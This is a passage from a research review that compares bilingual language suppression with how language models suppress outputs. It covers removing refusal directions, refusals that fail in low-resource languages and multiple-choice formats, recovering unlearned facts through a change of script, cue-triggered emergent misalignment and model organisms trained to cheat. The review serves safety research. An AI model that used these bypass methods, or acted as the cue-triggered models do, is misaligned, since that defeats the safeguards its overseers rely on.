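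Competition explains this result well, since English stopped winning once those neurons no longer supported it. However, the search ranked neurons by how much they helped the wrong word, so it could not have found a component that normally inhibits English.

Other neurons support the language the model is supposed to use. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, studied three models that process questions in different languages in a largely shared region of activation space. Neurons found mainly in the final layer move the activations from this region towards a region typical of the output language. A separate group in earlier layers moves questions into the shared region. Switching off 1,000 of these earlier neurons in LLaMA3-8B, about 0.2% of the total, lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.15 on Italian questions that the model could usually answer. The score on similar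 Korean questions fell only from 0.64 to 0.58.

This sequence is similar to Green's, in which a speaker forms a concept before choosing words in one language. But the late neurons work by adding support for a language, and Tezuka and Inoue selected them for doing so. Moving towards Japanese may also mean moving away from English, the same difficulty that arose with directions between opposites. The evidence on language confusion favours competition only moderately, because none of these experiments was designed to detect inhibition.

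### How the slips compare with bilingual intrusions

The direction of the errors also favours competition. Llama3-8B wrote 99.8% of its lines in the right language when the prompt was in English, but only 17.1% for Japanese and 15.1% for Hindi. Most of the errors were in English, so the stronger language was replacing weaker ones. English-dominant bilinguals reading mixed paragraphs aloud tend to do the reverse, saying a Spanish word where the page has an English one. If the model had inhibited English too strongly, it should have had more trouble producing English than the other languages.

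The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each of these prompts used a single language, and bilingual readers hardly ever slip in single-language paragraphs. Llama3-8B is more like the Dutch learners of English who slipped into Dutch in spontaneous speech than like a fluent bilingual. A version of the model with further training in many languages got 98% of its lines right. Researchers looking for reversed dominance would have to make a model like that switch back and forth between languages.

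One word in the wrong language can also lead a model to write the rest of its answer in that language. Nie and colleagues replaced only the first wrong-language token in Llama3-8B's faulty responses with the one the multilingual version would have chosen. The share of responses written entirely in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. Much of the English in an answer to a Turkish question therefore comes from the model continuing in the language it has just used, similar to how a reader in the middle of a Spanish sentence may carry on in Spanish.

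Grammar affects models as well as bilingual readers, who return easily to the language that supplies a paragraph's basic structure. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, gave ten models factual questions that mixed English with another language. In the upper layers, the models' activations for a mixed question were closer to those for the same question written entirely in whichever language supplied the grammar.

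Reordering the words showed that vocabulary determined which language the activations were closer to, while grammar affected how much closer. Grammar also affected accuracy, with average scores of 14.8 on the English questions, 11.3 on mixed questions with English grammar and 8.7 on mixed questions with the other language's grammar. Park and colleagues scored answers but didn't count intrusions, so their results are more about how models read mixed text than how they keep a language out of what they write.

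### Refusals in other languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English often complies with the same request in another language. For Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, the question was whether such a model has a separate refusal process for each language or a shared one that sometimes fails. They tested models on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. These are the percentages of requests that three of the models did not refuse:

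| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while the models answered in other languages. Refusals fell sharply in every language where the models had been refusing reliably. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. With one of these removed, the models usually complied with around 90% of requests or more. The models therefore seem to use much the same process to refuse in all of these languages.

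If the process is shared, it must fail to start for some requests. Wang and colleagues trace the failures to how models represent the requests. In English, the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two clearly separate groups. In other languages the groups are closer together, and the harmful requests that the models answered lie between them. When they shifted the activations for these answered requests towards those for refused requests, the models refused nearly all of the requests they had answered.

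Poor separation doesn't explain everything, however. Separation can be measured with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and only 0.22 for German, yet the model refused almost as reliably in German as in English.

Yoruba was the only language in the experiment with very few resources for training models. In October 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse under each condition:

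| Language | No change | Removing the English direction | Removing the language's own direction | Adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 72.2 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 92.0 | 43 |

In English, the model failed to refuse only 4.9% of the time. The results for Belarusian were much like those for the languages in the original experiment, and the refusal direction computed from Belarusian also worked in English. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik did not reliably control refusal in any language. Removing the Bashkir direction even made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

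Ivanova concludes that transfer is a matter of degree and depends on how well the model already refuses in the language the direction comes from. This makes sense because comparing harmful and harmless Tajik prompts captures little about refusal if the model rarely refuses in Tajik.

The English refusal direction still affected refusals in Bashkir. The model refused about 12% of the Bashkir requests. Removing the direction reduced this to about 2%, and adding it raised it to 59%. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir using the same process it uses in English, but that process usually doesn't start. A check on harmless Bashkir requests would strengthen the evidence, since adding a refusal direction tends to make models refuse those too.

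These failures are non-engagement, because each request stood alone and there was no earlier refusal in the conversation to weaken. Developers may never have trained the model to refuse in Bashkir, or the training may not have carried over because the model doesn't detect that the requests are harmful. Ivanova's silhouette scores support the second possibility, falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.05 in Bashkir. Release occurred in these experiments only when researchers removed the direction from a model that had been refusing, as in Belarusian.

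Some of the failures may not be harmful. The rates count every response that isn't a refusal, and a model with a poor grasp of Tajik may give a confused or useless answer. In Belarusian, the model didn't refuse 24.7% of the requests, but a separate measure counted successful attacks on 16%. Ivanova also tested only one model, checked the machine translations without native speakers, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

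A test for release would have to change the language partway through a conversation. The model would refuse a request in English and then receive the same request in Bashkir, while researchers tracked the refusal signal. A matching conversation entirely in Bashkir would show how weak the signal is in that language without an earlier refusal. The signal might even be stronger after the switch than in the all-Bashkir conversation, because the English refusal would still be in the text and could make another refusal more likely.

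### Whether unlearning carries over

Unlearning allows a cleaner test, because researchers can first teach a model facts about invented people in a language they choose.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, with 174 combinations of language and script. They taught three families of models invented facts in one of 27 languages at a time, then applied three unlearning methods in the same language. GradDiff makes the unwanted answers less likely while training the model on facts it should keep. SimNPO does something similar with an objective adapted from preference training, and RMU disrupts the activations that the unwanted material produces.

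For comparison, they also trained models that never saw the facts to be forgotten. On their scale, 0% removal means that the right answer is as probable as before unlearning, and 100% means that it is only as probable as in a model that never learned it. They stopped unlearning once removal in the original language reached about 95%, so that a method couldn't look better just because it had run for longer. The average results were:

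| Method | Question and answer in the original language | Only the question in another language | Both in another language | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

Asking in one language and answering in another recovered little on average, because unlearning had removed at least 91% of that access. With SimNPO and RMU, more remained when the answer was also in another language, so their suppression seems partly tied to the wording of the answer. Most of the languages where forgetting transferred worst had little training data, but Russian and Chinese were also among them.

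The averages can mislead because models had less to forget in other languages. Learning a fact raised the average probability of the right answer by 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the original language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were. RMU left a large share of the knowledge in other languages, but there was little of it to begin with.

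GradDiff's 110.5% suggests that the method did something other than remove facts. A model that had lost a fact would give the right answer the same probability as a model that never learned it. GradDiff pushed the probability even lower, like the overshoot that makes the dominant language hard to use in Green's model. General damage to the language model's writing in those languages could have the same effect, so the figure alone doesn't establish inhibition.

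Changing only the script of a question can avoid the suppression. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers in ordinary Hindi script. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When they asked the same question in Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The language and the answer were the same, so the suppression depended on the question's script. This is a clear case of non-engagement, because the training barely affected the answer when the question was in Hindi script.

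Unlearning in more languages helps, but doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, models learned facts in six languages and unlearned them in three. Skow and colleagues chose the three with a method for predicting where forgetting would spread. When questioned across all six languages, the models still fully revealed about a quarter of the facts, and they revealed at least part of the answer about half the time. Unlearning in every language would leave fewer gaps, but it did more damage to the facts and language skills the models were supposed to keep.

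### Is the knowledge still there?

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, looked inside the models for the knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on information about 200 invented authors in English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish, then made them unlearn two of those authors. Their main method trained a model to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer.

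Forgetting spread unevenly across languages. Before unlearning, a Qwen model taught in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors to be forgotten. Unlearning in English cut that score by 90 points, but unlearning in German cut it by only 17 and in Chinese by 7. Forgetting spread more between languages that were related or shared a script.

Unlearning could work even in a language where the model seemed not to know the facts. A model taught in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English, but unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an English question reaches the same internal knowledge as a Turkish one, even if the model can't express the answer in English.

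This idea was tested by asking models questions in one language and requesting answers in another. When a model taught in English received German questions, it scored 61 points higher when it answered in English instead of German. For Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions, the gain was 27 to 30 points. The models had apparently not yet unlearned anything, so the improvement isn't release from suppression. It shows that a missing answer can result from difficulty expressing a fact in the language of the question, even without suppression. This is another reason to test a model in each language before unlearning.

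Other evidence suggests that the knowledge survived. Unlearning changed the activations for a question mostly in the later layers, while those in the early and middle layers stayed similar. Xiang and colleagues measured how unlearning a different set of authors changed the activations for English questions, and reversed that change in the original unlearned models. This restored about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also restored some answers in the other languages. Random changes of the same size had much weaker effects.

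The reversal contained no information about the forgotten authors, so the recovered answers must have come from the models' weights. This is release, as is removing the refusal direction in Belarusian, but in both cases researchers caused it by changing activations rather than the language. The percentages are upper limits because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention using the same questions they used to measure recovery.

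It is harder to tell whether the suppression was inhibition. Training a model to say "I don't know" strengthens a competing response, and reversing that training might only weaken that response. But Xiang and colleagues found similar patterns with two other methods, which make the right answer less probable without teaching a particular replacement. This makes inhibition more plausible, though they would have to track the withheld facts inside the model to confirm it.

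### Facts that persist in held-out languages

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, measured how often a fact that seems forgotten in one language is still available in another. They taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then had it unlearn some of the facts in the same languages. They held out Afrikaans and Spanish, using them only for testing. When the model failed to give a fact in one language, they checked whether it still gave that fact in the others.

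| Share of facts to forget | Still available in the held-out languages | Still available in the other training languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 15% |
| 3% | 12% | 37% |
| 5% | 15% | 31% |

More facts persisted in the training languages than in the held-out ones, even though the model had been trained to forget them in every training language. But the model had also learned the facts directly in those languages, whereas it could answer in held-out languages such as Afrikaans or Spanish only if the knowledge had transferred to them. A lower rate of persisting facts in a held-out language therefore doesn't mean that unlearning worked better there.

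The measure also counts a fact as forgotten whenever the model fails to give it, even if the model couldn't give it before. This may help explain the differences between languages. When the model had to forget 3% of the facts, those missing in Hebrew were still available in the other training languages 44% of the time, compared with 17% for those missing in English. The model is less likely to fail in English just from poor command of the language, so a wrong answer there may be better evidence of forgetting.

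This persistence is weak evidence against removal, because Hwang and colleagues' model learned every fact in eight languages and could have stored a separate copy for each language. Skow and colleagues taught each fact in only one language in their main test, so its return in another language is harder to explain by separate copies.

Some unlearning methods may get closer to removal. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested six methods in five languages, plus Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Only their own method achieved statistically significant forgetting across any pair of languages. It removes directions in the model's weights that carry the unwanted material. Removing directions that the languages shared harmed performance in all of them, while removing those specific to one language mainly affected that language.

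We can't always learn much about language from the failure of the other methods, because most of them also failed when Lizzo and Heck trained and tested the models entirely in English. More informatively, unlearning in all but one language improved forgetting in the language left out, whichever it was. Forgetting also spread to Hindi script better from Hindi in Latin letters than from English. Script was therefore less of a barrier than in the Hindi example from Skow and colleagues, perhaps because the two experiments used different methods and models.

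These experiments mostly test non-engagement. Unlearning changes the weights once, and they stay the same whichever language the next question is in. If a fact is missing in English but available in Russian, the training had less effect on the Russian answer; the change of language hasn't weakened a suppressing process.

### Translation as a test

Translating content requires understanding it but not endorsing it. Someone who translates a threatening letter has to represent the threat and put it into words, but isn't threatening anyone. In Green's model, a translator can do this because the source word activates its concept before inhibition takes effect. A comparable test would check whether a language model suppresses the content itself or only certain uses of it.

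None of the refusal or unlearning experiments in this section asked the models to translate, although the researchers used translation to prepare prompts and, in some cases, to score answers. Zhang and colleagues did test translation, by counting characters from the wrong script. Their results show that a model usually doesn't mix languages while translating, but they don't show what happens when the text contains something the model would normally withhold.

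To test refusal, researchers could ask a model to translate a passage that it would refuse to write itself, along with a harmless passage of similar difficulty. If the model refuses to translate the first passage, the content alone may be enough to trigger refusal. If it agrees, the accuracy of the translation would help distinguish inhibition from competition. The model should leave out or mistranslate the dangerous words more often than equally rare harmless ones if it inhibits the content. The translation should be accurate once the model has begun it if a stock refusal normally outcompetes the answer.

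Translation errors could help show whether a model is still suppressing a fact it has unlearned. An accurate translation would reveal little, because the source text supplies the fact. Suppose a model has unlearned which genre an invented author writes in, and then has to translate a sentence that names the genre. If it has truly lost the fact, it should translate the sentence normally, as should a model that never learned it. If the unlearned model gets the genre wrong more often than the untaught model does, or more often than it does in similar sentences about other authors, it is still suppressing the answer.

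## Changing the format, the setting or the training

People use "distribution shift" for two different changes. In one, the model's weights stay the same but it receives an unfamiliar kind of input, such as a multiple-choice question instead of an open one. In the other, developers train the model further, which changes its weights. Only the first can cause release in the bilingual sense, because a speaker who stops inhibiting Spanish still has the same vocabulary and control system, whereas further training can alter or destroy the process that was holding an output back.

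### Refusal in multiple-choice questions

Developers often use multiple-choice questions to test how much a model knows about dangerous subjects. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two models 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security in two formats. The multiple-choice prompt included four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, while the open prompt left out the options.

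Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10% of the time in the open format, and Qwen3-8B about 1%. Both models almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, even on the questions that Llama usually refused in the open format. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest, so refusal training had not removed the knowledge.

The multiple-choice format seems to have barely activated refusal. For the open questions that Llama usually refused, similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12, on a scale from 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). For the same questions with options, it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Removing the refusal direction made refusals less likely in the open format but barely changed the letters the model chose. If refusal had been active but slightly weaker than the tendency to answer with a letter, removing it should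 have made the letters more probable.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. They switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that most favoured the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65. The probability of "I", the word that opens nearly all of Llama's refusals, rose from less than 0.01 to 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

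This fits competition, but only a comparison with an unrelated word, such as "The", could show whether refusal gained more than other words did. The heads also can't explain why refusal failed to start, because they were in layers 24 to 31 and the refusal direction was already weak at layer 11. Competition may help decide the final token, but something earlier kept refusal from building up.

The instruction to reply with only a letter apparently made Llama less likely to start a refusal. When the prompt listed the options without that instruction, "I", the usual first word of a refusal, still had a probability of about 0.5 on the questions Llama usually refused. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05 in every wording the researchers tried. A refusal also fits the required format poorly, because the instruction leaves no room for a sentence.

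Like the missing refusals in Bashkir, these are cases of non-engagement. The evidence comes mainly from Llama. In Qwen, readings along the refusal direction were close to zero in both formats, and switching off the letter heads did not restore refusals.

### Misbehaviour tied to its training context

Developers also try to suppress misbehaviour that a model has picked up in training. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model misbehave far more widely, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies that seem to prevent it and found that the misbehaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the bad examples.

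One remedy is to mix harmless data into the training set. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversation. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the usual test questions but reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in the form of Python code.

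It worked better to train on harmless conversations after the insecure code. After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python format and to almost none without that format.

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. One dataset included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, and models trained on it said they were Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the dataset's formatting. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this when the instruction was absent after training, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also made them claim to be Hitler fairly often. Results varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation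 prompt caused fewer problems.

It is tempting to say that the harmless data taught the models to inhibit their misbehaviour outside certain settings. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether harmless data was necessary by leaving it out. Three models learned only from harmful advice, and every training prompt told them to answer between a pair of tags. Their rates of misaligned answers to unrelated questions depended on whether that cue was present:

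| Subject of the harmful advice | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |
| Sports | 1.3–2.5% | 8.8–26.3% |
| Finance | 6.3–16.3% | 21.3–40.0% |

Models that learned the medical advice without a cue misbehaved 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. Including the cue in training therefore confined most of the misbehaviour to prompts that contained it. The wording didn't have to match the training cue exactly. One model trained with a cue that asked for replies beginning "it looks like a duck" misbehaved in 17.5% of its answers to that cue and 23.8% when the phrase was "it quacks like a duck".

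This training did not reward the models for withholding the misbehaviour in ordinary conversation, so there is little reason to assume that a process inhibited it there. More likely, the models learned to misbehave in response to the cue, and their earlier training produced a stronger competing response everywhere else. If so, the cue strengthens the misbehaviour rather than releasing it from inhibition.

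Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, describe a malicious character that lies dormant until a cue activates it. They trained models to answer the same questions maliciously after a cue and helpfully without one, and the malicious traits then appeared mainly when the cue was present. The result would be the same whether the cue released a suppressed character, as "dormant" suggests, or only strengthened the malicious response.

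A change of setting can also produce misbehaviour without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice, presented either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, and then asked it unrelated questions. The rate of misaligned answers was higher with the earlier answers, by 30.0 percentage points for advice about finance and 31.6 points for advice about extreme sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

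Asking Gemini to continue in the same style raised the rate for the financial documents from 0% to 68.0%. Harmful text therefore had little effect on the model's behaviour until the prompt presented it as an example to follow. In Green's terms, this resembles a change of task schema more than a loss of inhibition. The gap was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in several other models, so it isn't a general property of language models.

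### Steering on unfamiliar inputs

Subtracting a direction from a model's activations suppresses a behaviour by a known amount, so researchers can keep the suppression at full strength while they change the input. They can't do this with a bilingual speaker.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using directions computed from contrasting answers. One target was sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Raj tested directions built from questions about politics on questions about language research, and vice versa. The directions changed sycophancy as intended in 14 of 16 cases. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median direction kept 46.5% of that effect on the new subject.

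Moving from multiple-choice answers to free text caused more trouble. An AI judge scored the text from 0 to 4 for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Making things up | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could still both raise and lower sycophancy. Subtracting the refusal direction reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them. For making things up, adding and subtracting the direction both raised the score slightly. There were only 24 prompts for each behaviour, so small differences are weak evidence.

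Other research supports this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which steering had less effect when extra instructions changed the setting, and had the opposite of the intended effect on many individual inputs. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that a direction could become much less effective when models had to write summaries or emails. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the effect depended mainly on the setting where researchers applied a direction, and much less on where the direction came from.

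Using several directions at once may not solve the problem for refusal. Wang and Miehling (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that even five directions together did not reliably capture refusal in general contexts.

When a steered model shows the suppressed behaviour on a new kind of input, the program is still subtracting the same direction at the same strength, but that direction matches the behaviour less well in the new setting. A model's own suppressing process could fail in the same way, and anyone looking only at the output might mistake that failure for a release of suppression.

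### Further training that weakens refusal

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job, and this can weaken its refusals. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked this weakening inside Llama-3.1-8B as they trained it on just ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated the model's original refusal directions less and less. Refusal directions recomputed from the retrained model had also rotated away from the original ones. Attacks succeeded more often as these changes grew.

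We would expect release to weaken the signal, but here the process that produces the signal had changed too. Asif and Amiri also developed a training method that penalises changes along the original refusal directions. Models trained this way resisted attacks about as well as they had before fine-tuning, which supports the view that damage to those directions causes much of the lost refusal.

The training examples don't have to be harmful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained models to give ordinary, helpful answers to harmless requests that they had tended to refuse. They then made harmful requests and had an AI judge score the responses from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. These are the average scores on one of their three tests:

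| Model | Trained on ordinary harmless data | Trained on harmless requests it tended to refuse | Trained on harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Wang and colleagues found that training caused a model to lose much of its refusal of harmful requests only if the model initially refused many of the training requests and could not learn a narrow rule for when to answer them. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused more than 90% of the requests in each of two training sets. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the set that allowed a narrow rule, and 69% after training on the other.

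The harmless examples apparently weakened a refusal process that the model also uses for dangerous requests. This fits Son and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal share much of their direction. Like most earlier refusal experiments, this one didn't track the withheld knowledge, so it doesn't show whether refusal had inhibited that knowledge or outcompeted it.

### How long suppression lasts

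Training can suppress a behaviour without making the suppression durable. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared methods by first creating two *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem.

One organism cheated on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had endorsed it. The *exploit rate* is the share of questions that a model gets right without a hint but answers with the planted wrong option when the hint is there. This training raised GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

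The researchers then tried to suppress the cheating in several ways:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trained the model on 1,000 questions that included a misleading hint, each with sound reasoning and the right answer.
- *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write several answers to each question and rewarded the correct ones.
- *Gradient ascent*, an unlearning method, made the cheating answers less likely.
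- *PEARL*, the paper's own method, is a version of GRPO that also makes the model continue from partly written cheating answers, so it learns to recover after starting badly.

Gradient ascent left the exploit rate at 44.7%. The other three methods brought it much lower, and He and colleagues then trained those models further, either on more examples of cheating or on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning. The exploit rates in GPT-OSS-20B were:

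| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL had the lowest cheating rate at every stage, but much of its advantage came from starting lower. Training on unrelated reasoning roughly doubled the odds of cheating for each of the three methods. Training on the 2,000 cheating examples multiplied the odds by about 9 after supervised fine-tuning and about 14 after PEARL. The lower rate is still better for a developer, but these figures don't show that PEARL made the cheating harder to bring back.

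In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL's under heavy retraining. The exploit rate started at 3.9% with supervised fine-tuning and 1.6% with PEARL. After retraining on 500 cheating examples, both rates were about 7.5%, and after 2,000, supervised fine-tuning had the lower rate. He and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning did well because its examples directly targeted the hints. GRPO alone failed in this model, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8% and damaging the model's ability to answer ordinary questions. Training on unrelated reasoning then lowered the rate to 5.2%, so harmless training can also reduce a bad behaviour.

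The second organism learned to write insecure code and then gave misaligned answers to many kinds of questions. No hint marked when it would misbehave, so the researchers had to use general safety examples to suppress the behaviour. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 29.5% to 3.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 1.0% with a version of PEARL that began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rates rose to 14.8% and 1.7%, respectively.

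PEARL's lower starting point can't explain its greater durability here, since the odds of a misaligned answer rose more than fourfold after supervised fine-tuning and less than twofold after PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning did not bring the behaviour back with either method.

PEARL trains a model to recover from a bad start, which resembles the monitoring that lets a bilingual speaker stop partway through a wrong word. A behaviour suppressed this way could stay rare even if the model started it as often as before, because the model would correct itself more often. He and colleagues measured the finished answers, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from recovery and how much from fewer bad starts.

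### What a fast return can show

If a suppressed ability returns quickly after further training, this suggests that the model retained something. It doesn't show that the model was inhibiting the ability, because partial forgetting would also explain the quick return. Similarly, we wouldn't conclude that a person had been inhibiting a poem just because they took an hour to memorise it and can relearn it in five minutes.

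*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) provides good evidence that something survives in a model's weights after unlearning. Models that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic relearned them quickly. New models trained from random weights to imitate the unlearned ones had the same gaps, but relearned the missing abilities much more slowly. Imitating the outputs apparently did not transfer whatever had made relearning fast.

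The speed of learning still has to be compared with the right baseline, because an advanced model can learn many new things quickly. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without rewarding them for predicting the right reply to check. When they added that training, the models needed less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% including a preparatory stage. The models had learned much of what they needed from the rest of chess, and had no previously trained skill to recover.

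To show that an ability survived suppression, researchers should therefore compare the suppressed model with an equally advanced one that never learned the ability. The cheating experiment allows only a rough comparison with first learning. The original training multiplied GPT-OSS-20B's odds of cheating by about 7, and retraining after supervised fine-tuning multiplied them by about 9 with a similar number of examples. The cheating came back only slightly faster than the model first learned it, and differences in how the researchers ran the two stages could explain the difference in speed.

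Even if further training restores a missing output much faster than the model first learned it, this wouldn't show that the output had been inhibited. Training can restore an output by strengthening it, weakening its rivals or damaging a process that inhibits it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared unlearned models with models that had learned to answer "I don't know" or to prefer a refusal. The models that had learned these replies recovered almost all of the withheld answers within a few steps of training, while the unlearned models recovered less. Competition explains this well, since a stock reply can be easy to replace when the model still knows the answer.

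Some knowledge may also be unreachable by any prompt yet easy to relearn. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or other cue can recover it without changing the weights, and erased if none can. It classes two common unlearning methods as erasure, although it says light fine-tuning can restore some of what they erase. A fact that only fine-tuning can restore wouldn't be inhibited in the way "perro" is, because a bilingual speaker can say "perro" again without relearning it.
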